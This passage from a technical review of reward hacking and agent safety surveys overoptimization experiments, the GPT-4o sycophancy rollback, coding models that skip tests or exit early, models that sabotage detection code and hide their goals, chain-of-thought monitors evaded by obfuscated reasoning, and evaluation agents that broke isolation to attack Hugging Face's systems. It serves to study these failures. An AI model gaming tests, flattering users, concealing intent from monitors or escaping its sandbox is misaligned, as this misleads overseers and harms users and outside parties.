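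OpenAI suggested that demonstrations or a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented the circling, since most people would try to finish the race. It also warned that a reward inferred by a neural network could be high in situations that match no sensible goal, and work on learned rewards soon produced examples.

### Reward models that stopped learning

In a 2017 experiment, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model only on comparisons from the beginning of training. The comparisons came from a simulated judge, so human error did not affect the results. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

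Christiano and colleagues attribute this to distribution shift, which caused the reward model to capture only part of the true reward. An agent with random weights loses most of its points, so the early clips probably showed it losing many points and winning few. A reward model could learn from them that missing the ball is bad without learning that getting it past the opponent is good.

Ibarz and colleagues ran a harsher test in 2018. They froze the reward model from their most successful run in each game and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside a changing reward model, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those games, the predicted reward rose sharply while the true score collapsed.

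Each frozen reward model had already trained one successful agent, so it was not simply bad. The new agent took a different path through the game and found loopholes that the first agent had not exploited, or that later comparisons had corrected. A reward model's accuracy therefore depends on which policy it is scoring.

When labeling continued, the judge could mark an exploit as bad as soon as it became common. In some runs, scores still fell temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained mistakes. But Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when feedback was frozen. They credit a human in the loop with preventing it, although a program supplied the judgments in most of their experiments. The evidence supports continued labeling by a judge who can recognize the exploit, which requires more than having a person present.

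### Measuring the turning point

Finding the point at which optimizing a language model starts to do harm would take many human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model in place of people in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated the score of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the true quality of a response. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers then trained "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They optimized a policy against each proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

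They used two methods of optimization. In best-of-*n* sampling, the policy writes *n* responses and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score, so the policy's weights never change. The other method was PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed these two curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

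Both curves start at zero, rise, and then fall. The coefficient α describes the initial improvement, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors outweigh it. Their values differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model.

For example, with the invented coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.25, the first curve gives a true reward of *d*(1 − 0.25*d*). The reward peaks at *d* = 2, where its slope, 1 − 0.5*d*, is zero. The KL there is 4 nats (the unit of KL when the logarithms are natural). For best-of-*n* sampling, the KL is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so 4 nats corresponds to choosing the best of about 148 samples.

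| Samples per prompt | KL in nats | *d* | True reward (invented example) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Choosing among 60,000 samples here gives worse responses than choosing among ten, although the chosen response has a higher proxy score. Gao and colleagues selected the form of the best-of-*n* curve using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

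The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The formula cannot be right very close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite. Reinforcement learning used much more KL than best-of-*n* sampling, both to improve the responses and to over-optimize them, so a KL that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other. The methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score.

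Larger reward models gave higher gold scores and were more robust to optimization. More data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times did not improve the gold score, whereas using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from better responses, but both peaked at almost the same KL. Only these two policy sizes were tested, so the result is weak evidence about much larger models.

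### Why true quality falls

Random error in the reward model would explain a disappointing improvement but not a decline. Suppose that the proxy score is the true quality *X* plus an independent error *Z*, that both follow bell curves, and that both average zero. Among responses with proxy score *s*, the average true quality is then

$$\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)} \times s$$

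If true quality has a variance of 1 and the error has a variance of 0.25, responses with a proxy score of 2 have an average true quality of 1.6. Selecting more strongly for the proxy still improves true quality, but by less than the proxy score rises.

Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to distribution shift. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the reward model's training data, so it learns to score length highly. Optimization then produces answers longer than any in that data, and the extra length no longer helps. In other experiments, the researchers had seen policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

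Methods without a separate reward model also over-optimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve fitted to over-optimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL. Penalizing length removes one known shortcut but leaves others available. The penalty changed how much quality the models gained at each KL but did not stop over-optimization, and may have made it worse.

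Gao's experiment leaves out cases where human labels differ from what people want, because the gold model is correct by definition. In 2017, OpenAI used human feedback to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The hand instead learned to hold itself between the camera and the ball, so that it seemed to the judge to be grasping it. A reward model that perfectly predicted the judge's choices would still have rewarded this behavior.

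### Responses that please the user

Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them regardless of the facts, is a similar failure in language models. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic studied its source in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). In the human comparisons they examined, agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which response people preferred. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic response over a correct one.

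In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had decided the behavior was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version.

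The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings can favor agreeable responses. In some cases, the model's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse. This was OpenAI's own early assessment, and it doesn't measure how much each change contributed.

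The problem got through testing because the tests had the same weakness as the reward. People who enjoy flattery will rate it well in a trial just as they do in training. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users, which tracked measures such as ratings and preferences. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation among its release tests and released the model because the trial users had responded well.

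OpenAI then added sycophancy to its release tests and promised to treat behavioral problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release even when the evidence is only qualitative. The promise matters because testers often notice a failure in the reward before the company can measure it, and by the time it can, the behavior may already have reached users.

### Programs that pass the tests

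Training on verifiable rewards, such as passing unit tests, avoids rewarding flattery, but tests check only what the people who wrote them thought of. Bowen Baker, who had led the Minecraft imitation project, and colleagues at OpenAI described the consequences in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They were training a reasoning model to write software and rewarded it when its code passed a set of tests.

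The model learned two tricks that worked across many tasks. One made the program exit early in a way the grader counted as success, and the other skipped the tests. Both earned the full reward without solving the problem, much as the CoastRunners boat scored points without doing its intended task. Unlike in the boat's case, the model's written reasoning often included its plan to cheat.

A trick that works on one programming exercise is easier to tolerate than a general habit of cheating. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether the first leads to the second in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025. The experiment had three steps:

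1. They took a pretrained model and gave it information about ways to cheat on programming tests, either through further training on specially written documents or through the prompt.
2. They trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks from Anthropic's production training, chosen because those tricks worked on them.
3. They tested it for other kinds of misbehavior that this training had not rewarded.

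The model's scores on the other tests got worse at about the same point that it learned to cheat. It cooperated with people who had harmful aims and reasoned about harmful goals of its own. When asked simple questions about its goals, it planned in half of its responses to hide them. In one test, when researchers asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

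Ordinary RLHF safety training made the model behave well in conversations like those in the training, but much of the misbehavior remained in agent tasks. This is an example of distribution shift affecting safety training. A developer who tested only conversations could have concluded that the problem was solved.

MacDiarmid and colleagues then changed the instructions during reinforcement learning to describe cheating as acceptable, a technique they call "inoculation prompting". One added line reduced the other misbehavior by 75% to 90%, although the model still cheated in more than 99% of attempts. They explain the result by proposing that the model had learned from its pretraining text to associate cheating with other bad conduct, so reinforcing one also strengthened the other. When the instructions permit cheating, it is no longer a sign of bad character.

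The study shows that training on real tasks can produce this spread, but not how often it happens in normal development, because the researchers had taught the model the tricks and chosen tasks where those tricks worked. Inoculation also doesn't stop the model from skipping the tests, so a developer who wants working software still has to prevent that.

### Cheating in the evaluations of 2026

By 2026, cheating by models had made some measurements of their ability hard to interpret. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave two estimates, neither of which it considered robust: 11.3 hours if attempts involving cheating counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

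Both estimates come from the same attempts, but the larger is about 24 times the smaller. Counting successes achieved by cheating would credit the model with work it had not done. Counting them as failures may understate its ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Evaluators can't distinguish between these cases from the score alone, so they have to examine how the model reached its answers.

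The following month, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and four days later OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source. OpenAI and METR published reports in August. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorized channel, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

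METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying more to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked than to steal the answers. If that is right, their aim was similar to that in the earlier cases, since they were looking for information about the score instead of doing the assigned task. The consequences were much more serious than in a boat race because the agents could reach computers outside the test.

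The incident does not establish that reward hacking in training caused the behavior. It happened during an evaluation, and a model can look for a way around a test even if it was never rewarded for that trick. MacDiarmid's experiment makes a connection plausible, but testing for one would require comparing otherwise similar models trained with and without opportunities to cheat.

### Fresh judgments

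Collecting new judgments as the policy changes has the best support from agent research. In the 2017 and 2018 experiments, it worked much better in several games than using a reward model that had stopped learning. Language-model developers soon adopted a slower version. Bai and colleagues, for example, updated their reward model about once a week.

Wiliński and colleagues reproduced the comparison with a language model in 2026, using PARED and its discriminator. They started from a fine-tuned model whose reward gave credit for length, among other features. When they froze the discriminator, the average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the demonstrations averaged 532. When they regularly refitted it on the policy's latest responses, length stayed near 648 tokens.

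The frozen version beat the original model in 58.1% of decided comparisons, against 85.8% for the version with refitting. The discriminator's rankings also showed the failure. By the end of the frozen run, it ranked the demonstration above the policy's response in fewer than 8% of pairs, so it usually rated the policy's responses as more typical of the demonstrations than the demonstrations themselves. Developers can check for this reversal without asking anyone to judge quality.

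When the researchers removed length from the features, refitting made little difference, with win rates of 84.6% and 83.7%. The benefit of refitting therefore depends on whether the policy has found something to exploit. Refitting also needed no new human labels in this case, because the demonstrations stayed the same and only the examples of the policy's behavior changed.

Gao and colleagues used their fitted curve to predict how much fresh comparisons should help. Suppose that a developer covers a distance *d* in *k* equal rounds and trains a new reward model before each one. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score rises by

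$$\beta\, d \ln k$$

In an invented example with α = 1, β = 0.5 and *d* = 4, a single reward model gives a gold score of about 1.2, while four rounds give 4.0. The researchers did not test this prediction, and they expected it to fail if the rounds became too short. Additional rounds also do not reduce the proxy's ordinary random error, because they correct only the part of the error that grows with distance.

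Collecting new judgments of a model's outputs helps limit reward hacking only if the judges notice it. The GPT-4o update, for example, used new thumbs-up ratings from users of the deployed model, and these probably made it flatter users more. A code reviewer who sees only that the tests passed will keep approving programs that skip them.

### Several reward models instead of one

Ensembles also appeared in the agent work, where Christiano and colleagues averaged three reward models, partly so that they could use disagreement among the models to choose comparisons. Later researchers used this disagreement to set rewards more cautiously. A developer can reward a response according to the lowest score in the ensemble, so that one model's mistake is not enough for an exploit to earn a high reward.

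Suppose three reward models give an ordinary answer scores of 2, 2 and 2, and a strange answer scores of 8, 1 and 0. The strange answer has the higher average, 3 to 2, but the ordinary answer has the higher minimum, 2 to 0. But if all three models learned to overvalue length, a long, empty answer can score 8 from each, and using the minimum does not prevent the error.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Thomas Coste and colleagues, 2023) used a version of Gao's setup and found that cautious ensembles almost eliminated overoptimization in best-of-*n* sampling. With PPO, the ensembles also needed a small KL penalty. *Helping or Herding?* (Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because the policy could exploit errors that all the members shared. Ensembles worked better when their reward models had been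 pretrained separately than when the models differed only in their fine-tuning.

An ensemble helps most with errors that vary by chance from one reward model to another. It can't make up for information that all the models lack, or correct a bias they share. For example, people tend to like flattery, and that would affect every model trained on their choices.

### Stopping early

The over-optimization curves suggest stopping training at the peak. Early stopping is a general machine learning technique that did not come from agent research. The KL penalty has a similar effect. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it raised the proxy score at a given KL but not the gold score, so it worked no better than stopping at the same KL. They warn that this may depend on their settings. Zheng and colleagues found a different benefit, which is that a penalty kept training from collapsing.

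The hard part is knowing where the peak is. The proxy score keeps rising past it, and the gold model that reveals it exists only in an experiment. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much movement a given number of comparisons can support. In their simplified theory, the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With *M* comparisons and a KL limit of *K*, the average improvement can be at most

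$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where *p* is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The second limit arises because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* responses. The data give no information about the rest, so the policy can do no better than find the best of those it knows about.

If *p* is 0.01, an invented value, 100,000 comparisons support a KL of about 7.6 nats. A million comparisons support 9.9 nats, which raises the greatest possible improvement by only 14%. Under this theory, a developer who doubles the data should raise the KL limit by about 0.7 nats, because a larger increase would add risk without any improvement that the data could justify.

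To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. The peak gold score grew very slowly with the number of comparisons, as predicted. For the smallest proxy, the square root of the logarithm of that number explained 99.2% of the variation and the plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the results barely distinguish the two. Growth in direct proportion to the number of comparisons explained only 57%.

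They selected or reweighted responses that the starting model had already written, without training a policy, and used no human labels. All the comparisons were also collected before optimization, so the slow growth is not a reason to avoid collecting new ones later. Developers still need human comparisons to decide when to stop optimizing.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Developers can look for signs of reward hacking in a language model's written reasoning, which Atari agents do not produce. In Baker's 2025 experiments, GPT-4o checked a stronger model's reasoning and actions for cheating during that model's training. It caught 95% of the systematic hacks, compared with 60% when it was given only the actions.

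Baker and colleagues then added the monitor's judgment to the reward, so training also rewarded the model for satisfying the monitor. Moderate training reduced some of the cheating. With more optimization, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention in its reasoning, and the monitor missed most of the cheating. The researchers recommend against putting this direct pressure on the reasoning, even if that means giving up an easy way to improve behavior during training.

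In OpenAI's deliberative alignment, the judge does not see the model's reasoning during reinforcement learning, because rewarding the reasoning could teach the model to write innocent-looking thoughts. A developer can still use a monitor that reads the reasoning to find and repair faulty tasks, as long as the monitor's findings don't affect the model's reward. A stated plan to cheat is strong evidence of a problem, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that the model is honest.

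### Better tasks and tests

Repairing the task removes the reward for a known exploit. If CoastRunners had rewarded progress around the course, the boat would have gained nothing by circling. In programming tasks, a developer can run the tests in a separate process that the model's code cannot stop, and keep some tests hidden from the model. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that preventing the cheating also prevented the wider misbehavior that came with it, so fixing a grader can improve safety beyond programming.

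Agent research contributed a useful way to check such repairs. DeepMind's "AI Safety Gridworlds" evaluates agents with a measure of the intended behavior that is kept out of training. For a coding model, the equivalent is a set of hidden tests or a careful review of a sample of its solutions. If a repair works, these results should improve along with the training score.

A hidden test stops being independent once developers repeatedly use its scores to choose models. Developers also have to limit what a model can access while it works, because a hidden test is of little use if the model can find the scorer. Limiting access is as much a computer security problem as a machine learning one, and the Hugging Face incident showed that attempts to isolate agents from one another and from outside systems can fail even in an evaluation run by a leading lab.

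## Other safety problems studied in agents, and what became of them

An agent can behave unsafely even when no policy can exploit its reward. It can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, do damage while it is still learning, break things that the reward does not cover, or learn to avoid being switched off. It can also fail so rarely that ordinary tests miss the failure. Researchers studied these five problems in agents between about 2016 and 2022. Language-model developers adopted some of the methods from this work, and in other cases took up only the research questions.

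### Learning the wrong goal from a correct reward

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a policy trained with a correct reward competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. One used CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, generally ignoring the coin.

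Counting how often an agent gets the coin can hide this failure, because an agent running to the end of a level often touches the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The standard agent may have scored higher only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Running right and getting the coin earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward did not favor either goal. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn whichever goal is easier, because it depends on simpler features or because progress toward it comes more often. In another of their games, the agent earned points only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys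 before opening the last chest.

The CoinRun levels already varied in layout, but this did not prevent the problem. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the result.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning. By their definition, the model must still be capable of the intended task in the new situation, while its behavior fits some other goal. This excludes a model that simply stops working. Their examples from DeepMind include:

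- An agent had to visit colored spheres in the right order and learned to follow a partner that knew it. When the researchers substituted a partner that always chose a wrong order, the agent followed that one too. It scored far worse than a random policy, although it could observe the penalties.
- An agent trained for 25 steps at a time learned to collect shields, because monsters were nearly always present. In attempts of 200 steps it often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields at the expense of the apples that earned its reward. Training for 100 steps at a time fixed this.
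- Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, received ten examples of working out expressions with two unknown values, in which it first asked for those values. When asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?"

The partner example is the most informative about ordinary training because the researchers found the failure in an existing agent that they had not designed to fail.

### Telling it apart from reward hacking

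A developer can tell goal misgeneralization from reward hacking by scoring the unwanted behavior with the training reward. Langosco and colleagues point out that the score is high for reward hacking and low for goal misgeneralization. The CoastRunners boat earned more points than human players, so its designers needed a different reward. The designers of the CoinRun agent needed different training levels instead, because the reward was already zero when the agent missed the coin.

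This test is harder to apply when the reward comes from human judgments. InstructGPT gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that its training may have included few harmful requests, so that it learned to be informative in all cases, but they leave open whether the feedback itself was at fault. OpenAI had told its labelers to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred the harmful answer.

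To settle such a case, a developer could ask labelers, not the reward model, to judge the answer under the original instructions.

### A language model built to misgeneralize

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, deliberately created a language model that would fail in this way:

1. They took 375 multiple-choice questions and made two versions of each, one labeled "Distribution: A" and the other "Distribution: B".
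2. They wrote answers for two characters. "Alice" answered the A questions correctly and refused the B questions, while "Bob" did the reverse.
3. They fine-tuned a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters on all 1,500 transcripts, until it answered as each character about half the time.
4. They trained it by reinforcement learning on A questions only, with a reward for correct answers.

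Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on the A questions and fell from 40% to zero on the B questions, although the two sets were identical apart from the label. Training on B questions had the opposite effect.

A simplified model explains the result. Suppose the policy is a mixture of fixed characters, in which character *i* appears with probability $w_i$ and earns an average reward $r_i$ on the training tasks. If the probabilities are a softmax of adjustable scores $\eta_i$, so that $w_i$ is proportional to $e^{\eta_i}$, the policy gradient changes each score at the rate

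$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\left(r_i - \sum_j w_j r_j\right)$$

If the characters Alice and Bob are equally likely and earn rewards of 0.6 and 0, the average reward is 0.3, so Alice's score rises at a rate of 0.15 and Bob's falls at the same rate. Behavior on the B questions does not appear in the formula, so training does nothing to preserve it.

Barzdukas and colleagues also built a model whose performance depended on the year attached to each task. Training on tasks from 2025 improved its answers for that year, but it still underperformed on tasks from 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 tasks did not help with 2027. A developer who kept retraining such a model on recent tasks would still find that it underperformed on later ones.

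These experiments show that the failure can occur, but not how often, because the researchers wrote it into the fine-tuning data. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) provides some evidence from a less artificial test. A language-model agent always succeeded when it needed a key to open a door, but goal-like objects that served no purpose also influenced its behavior. The paper suggests that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The agent trained by Langosco and colleagues also overvalued keys, but it had learned this from its own rewards.

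Language-model researchers have thus taken up the question and the basic test, which is to change something that stayed the same throughout training. Agent research shows why that change matters. In two of the three games in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), all the training methods did well on levels where the right and wrong goals led to the same behavior, so only levels where they led to different behavior could reveal a problem.

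Varied training is harder to use as a remedy in language models, because nobody can list everything that stays fixed in their training. Judging each step of a model's work may not be enough either. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the evidence for step-by-step reward models comes mainly from mathematics and does not show that they can detect an agent pursuing the wrong goal over a long task.

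Researchers still use simple agents to look for general patterns in how training shapes goals. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether a developer can predict an agent's goals from how it was trained. It compares more than 100 training pipelines, testing the agents from each in over 250 unfamiliar environments.

### Unsafe exploration and the price of a cost

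Reinforcement learning requires an agent to try actions before it knows their results, and some of those actions may do harm. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, this was the robot with the wet mop. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed that researchers standardize on constrained reinforcement learning, which keeps harm separate from the reward. The agent receives a reward for the task and a cost for each unsafe event, and must keep the average cost within a limit *d*:

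$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

Here $J_R$ is the expected total reward and $J_C$ is the expected total cost. A common way to solve this is to combine the two with a multiplier λ, which cannot fall below zero:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

Training adjusts the policy to raise *L*. It also raises λ when the cost is above the limit and lowers λ when the cost is below it.

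Suppose a robot can earn 10 points by driving through hazards at a cost of 3, or 8 points by taking a safe route at no cost, and the cost limit is zero. At λ = 0.5, the hazardous route is worth 10 − 1.5 = 8.5, so the robot takes it. That exceeds the limit, so λ rises. Once λ passes ⅔, the safe route is worth more. With an ordinary penalty, the designer would have had to guess this weight in advance.

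OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a set of simulated environments for testing such methods. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes tasks in which robots named Point, Car and Doggo have to reach a goal without entering unsafe areas. Packt Hub, a technology news site, counted 18 environments for safe exploration and 9 more for checking whether an agent could do the task. OpenAI tested PPO and TRPO with and without a multiplier, along with constrained policy optimization. According to Neurohive's *OpenAI Releases Safety Gym for Reinforcement Learning*, these methods easily solved the simplest environments but could not solve the hardest.

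The multiplier does not make the first attempts safe. In the example, the robot drives through the hazards until λ has risen far enough, which is harmless only because the robot is simulated.

### The same constraint in Safe RLHF

Language-model researchers adopted this method with few changes. *Safe RLHF* (2023), by Dai and colleagues, trains one model to score helpfulness and a separate cost model to score harm. The cost model needs more than comparisons, because the Bradley-Terry formula determines only the differences between scores, while a limit on cost requires a fixed zero point. People therefore also label each response safe or unsafe. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives the cost model's loss for one pair as

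$$-\ln \sigma\big(c(y_1) - c(y_2)\big) - \ln \sigma\big(s_1\, c(y_1)\big) - \ln \sigma\big(s_2\, c(y_2)\big)$$

where $y_1$ is the more harmful response, *c* is the cost, and *s* is 1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. If the model gives a response a cost of 2, that response's label adds 0.13 to the loss if it says "unsafe" and 2.13 if it says "safe". Training therefore pushes unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it.

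The policy then learns from both scores, using the objective from agent research. As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes it, the quantity to raise is

$$\text{average of } r(x,y) - \lambda\,\big(c(x,y) - d\big)$$

PPO updates the policy, and the multiplier changes along with it. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which applies the method to models that also take images, gives the rule for the multiplier:

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\, \lambda_k\, J_C$$

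Here $J_C$ is the average cost minus the limit, and α is the step size. If λ is 1 and α is 0.1, λ rises to about 1.05 when the cost is 0.5 above the limit and falls to about 0.95 when it is 0.5 below. Safe RLHF keeps the KL penalty but splits it equally between the reward and the cost. Because it also divides the combined loss by 1 + λ, the strength of the penalty stays the same as λ changes.

*BeaverTails* (2023) applied this kind of training to Alpaca-7B, a small model that already followed instructions. Its cost scores fell on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. But a cost model assigned those scores, not people, so the trained model may have exploited the cost model's errors.

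A limit on the average cost can also permit rare but very harmful responses. If 99 responses have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, which satisfies a limit of zero. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several successors to Safe RLHF, including RAD, which constrains the distribution of costs instead of the average.

Safe RLHF adopted the algorithm but not the original concern with harm during learning. While a chatbot is being trained, a program scores its responses and no user acts on them, so a bad response does no damage. A bad response can do damage if the model trains with tools that can reach real systems. The multiplier offers little protection in that case, because it adjusts only after the agent has done the harm.

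### Side effects

A side effect is a change to the environment that the task did not require and the reward does not account for. The test in *AI Safety Gridworlds* resembles Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. A box blocks the agent's direct path to its goal. Pushing it straight down traps it permanently in a corner, while a slightly longer route leaves it movable. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports that the short route earns a reward of 45 but scores only 35 on the hidden measure of intended behavior, while the longer route earns 43 on both. An agent that maximizes the reward therefore takes the short route for two extra points and leaves the box stuck.

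The designer could add a penalty for the box, but would then need another for every other object. Researchers therefore looked for a general penalty on changing the environment. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed one in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), which compares the agent's situation with the one that would have resulted from doing nothing. The penalty is a weight β multiplied by

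$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s}\max\big(\rho(b, s) - \rho(u, s),\ 0\big)$$

where *S* is the set of all possible states, *u* is the current state, *b* is the state after doing nothing, and ρ(*u*, *s*) measures, from 0 to 1, how easily the agent can get from *u* to *s*. If putting the box in the corner makes 60% of states unreachable, the push costs 0.6β. Any β above about 3.3 then outweighs the two points. Moving the box sideways costs almost nothing, because the agent can push it back.

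A related method from Alexander Turner and colleagues, attainable utility preservation, penalizes changes in the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals.

Researchers have made little use of these penalties for text, probably because the formula has no good equivalent there. After a chatbot writes a token, the new state is just a longer text, and comparing which texts it could still write does not measure harm. Any harm comes from what a reader does with the answer, which a training program cannot simulate. Doing nothing is not a useful baseline either, since users want an answer.

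Agents that act on computers have revived the question, because they can delete files or change a database. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* includes text versions of the gridworld problems set in ordinary work, such as migrating a database or running a deployment pipeline. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave four language models the original grids as text. On the box puzzle, where the best possible score is about 45, the averages were:

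| Model | Reward | Hidden measure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 41.2 | 34.8 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 42.4 | 34.1 | 8.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.4 | 28.5 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 32.3 | 22.8 | 9.5 |

Çağatan and Zhao do not consider these gaps large. But if the largest hidden penalty is 10 points, for a box in the corner, even the smallest gap means that GPT-5-mini incurred a penalty in at least 64% of its attempts. The prompts did not mention the goal or safety, so the models had no instruction to leave the box movable. The experiment therefore measured their default behavior and did not test whether they would ignore a request to be careful.

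There is little sign that developers of computer agents have adopted the penalties themselves. Using the formula would require listing a computer's possible states and estimating which ones the agent could still reach. The underlying idea of reversibility is easier to apply. For example, a developer can let an agent edit files freely but require a person's approval before it deletes a backup.

### Agents that neither seek nor avoid interruption

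An operator who sees an agent about to do harm may need to stop it. If the agent would have earned a reward by continuing, it may learn to prevent the interruption, for instance by disabling the stop button. An agent that gains from being stopped may learn to provoke interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, studied how to prevent both behaviors. Roughly, an agent is safely interruptible if interruptions during training do not change the policy it eventually learns for acting uninterrupted.

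They proved that Q-learning, the method behind DQN, already has this property, and that a similar method called Sarsa needs only a small change. Both methods estimate the value *Q* of an action from the reward *r* that follows it and the value of the next situation, *s*′:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_a Q(s', a), \qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$$

Q-learning uses the best action available in *s*′, whereas Sarsa uses *a*′, the action the agent takes there. Suppose a corridor leads to a reward of 10, but an operator stops the agent there half the time, leaving it with nothing. A detour is worth 8. Ignoring discounting, Q-learning values the corridor at 10 and still chooses it. Sarsa values the corridor at 5 and learns to take the detour. To correct this, Sarsa can use the action the agent would have chosen without the interruption.

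The guarantee for Q-learning concerns what the agent learns in the long run. It requires the agent to keep trying every action in every situation, so interruptions cannot be so frequent that they prevent it from exploring. Orseau and Armstrong extended the result to ideal agents with unlimited computing power, but only in deterministic, computable environments.

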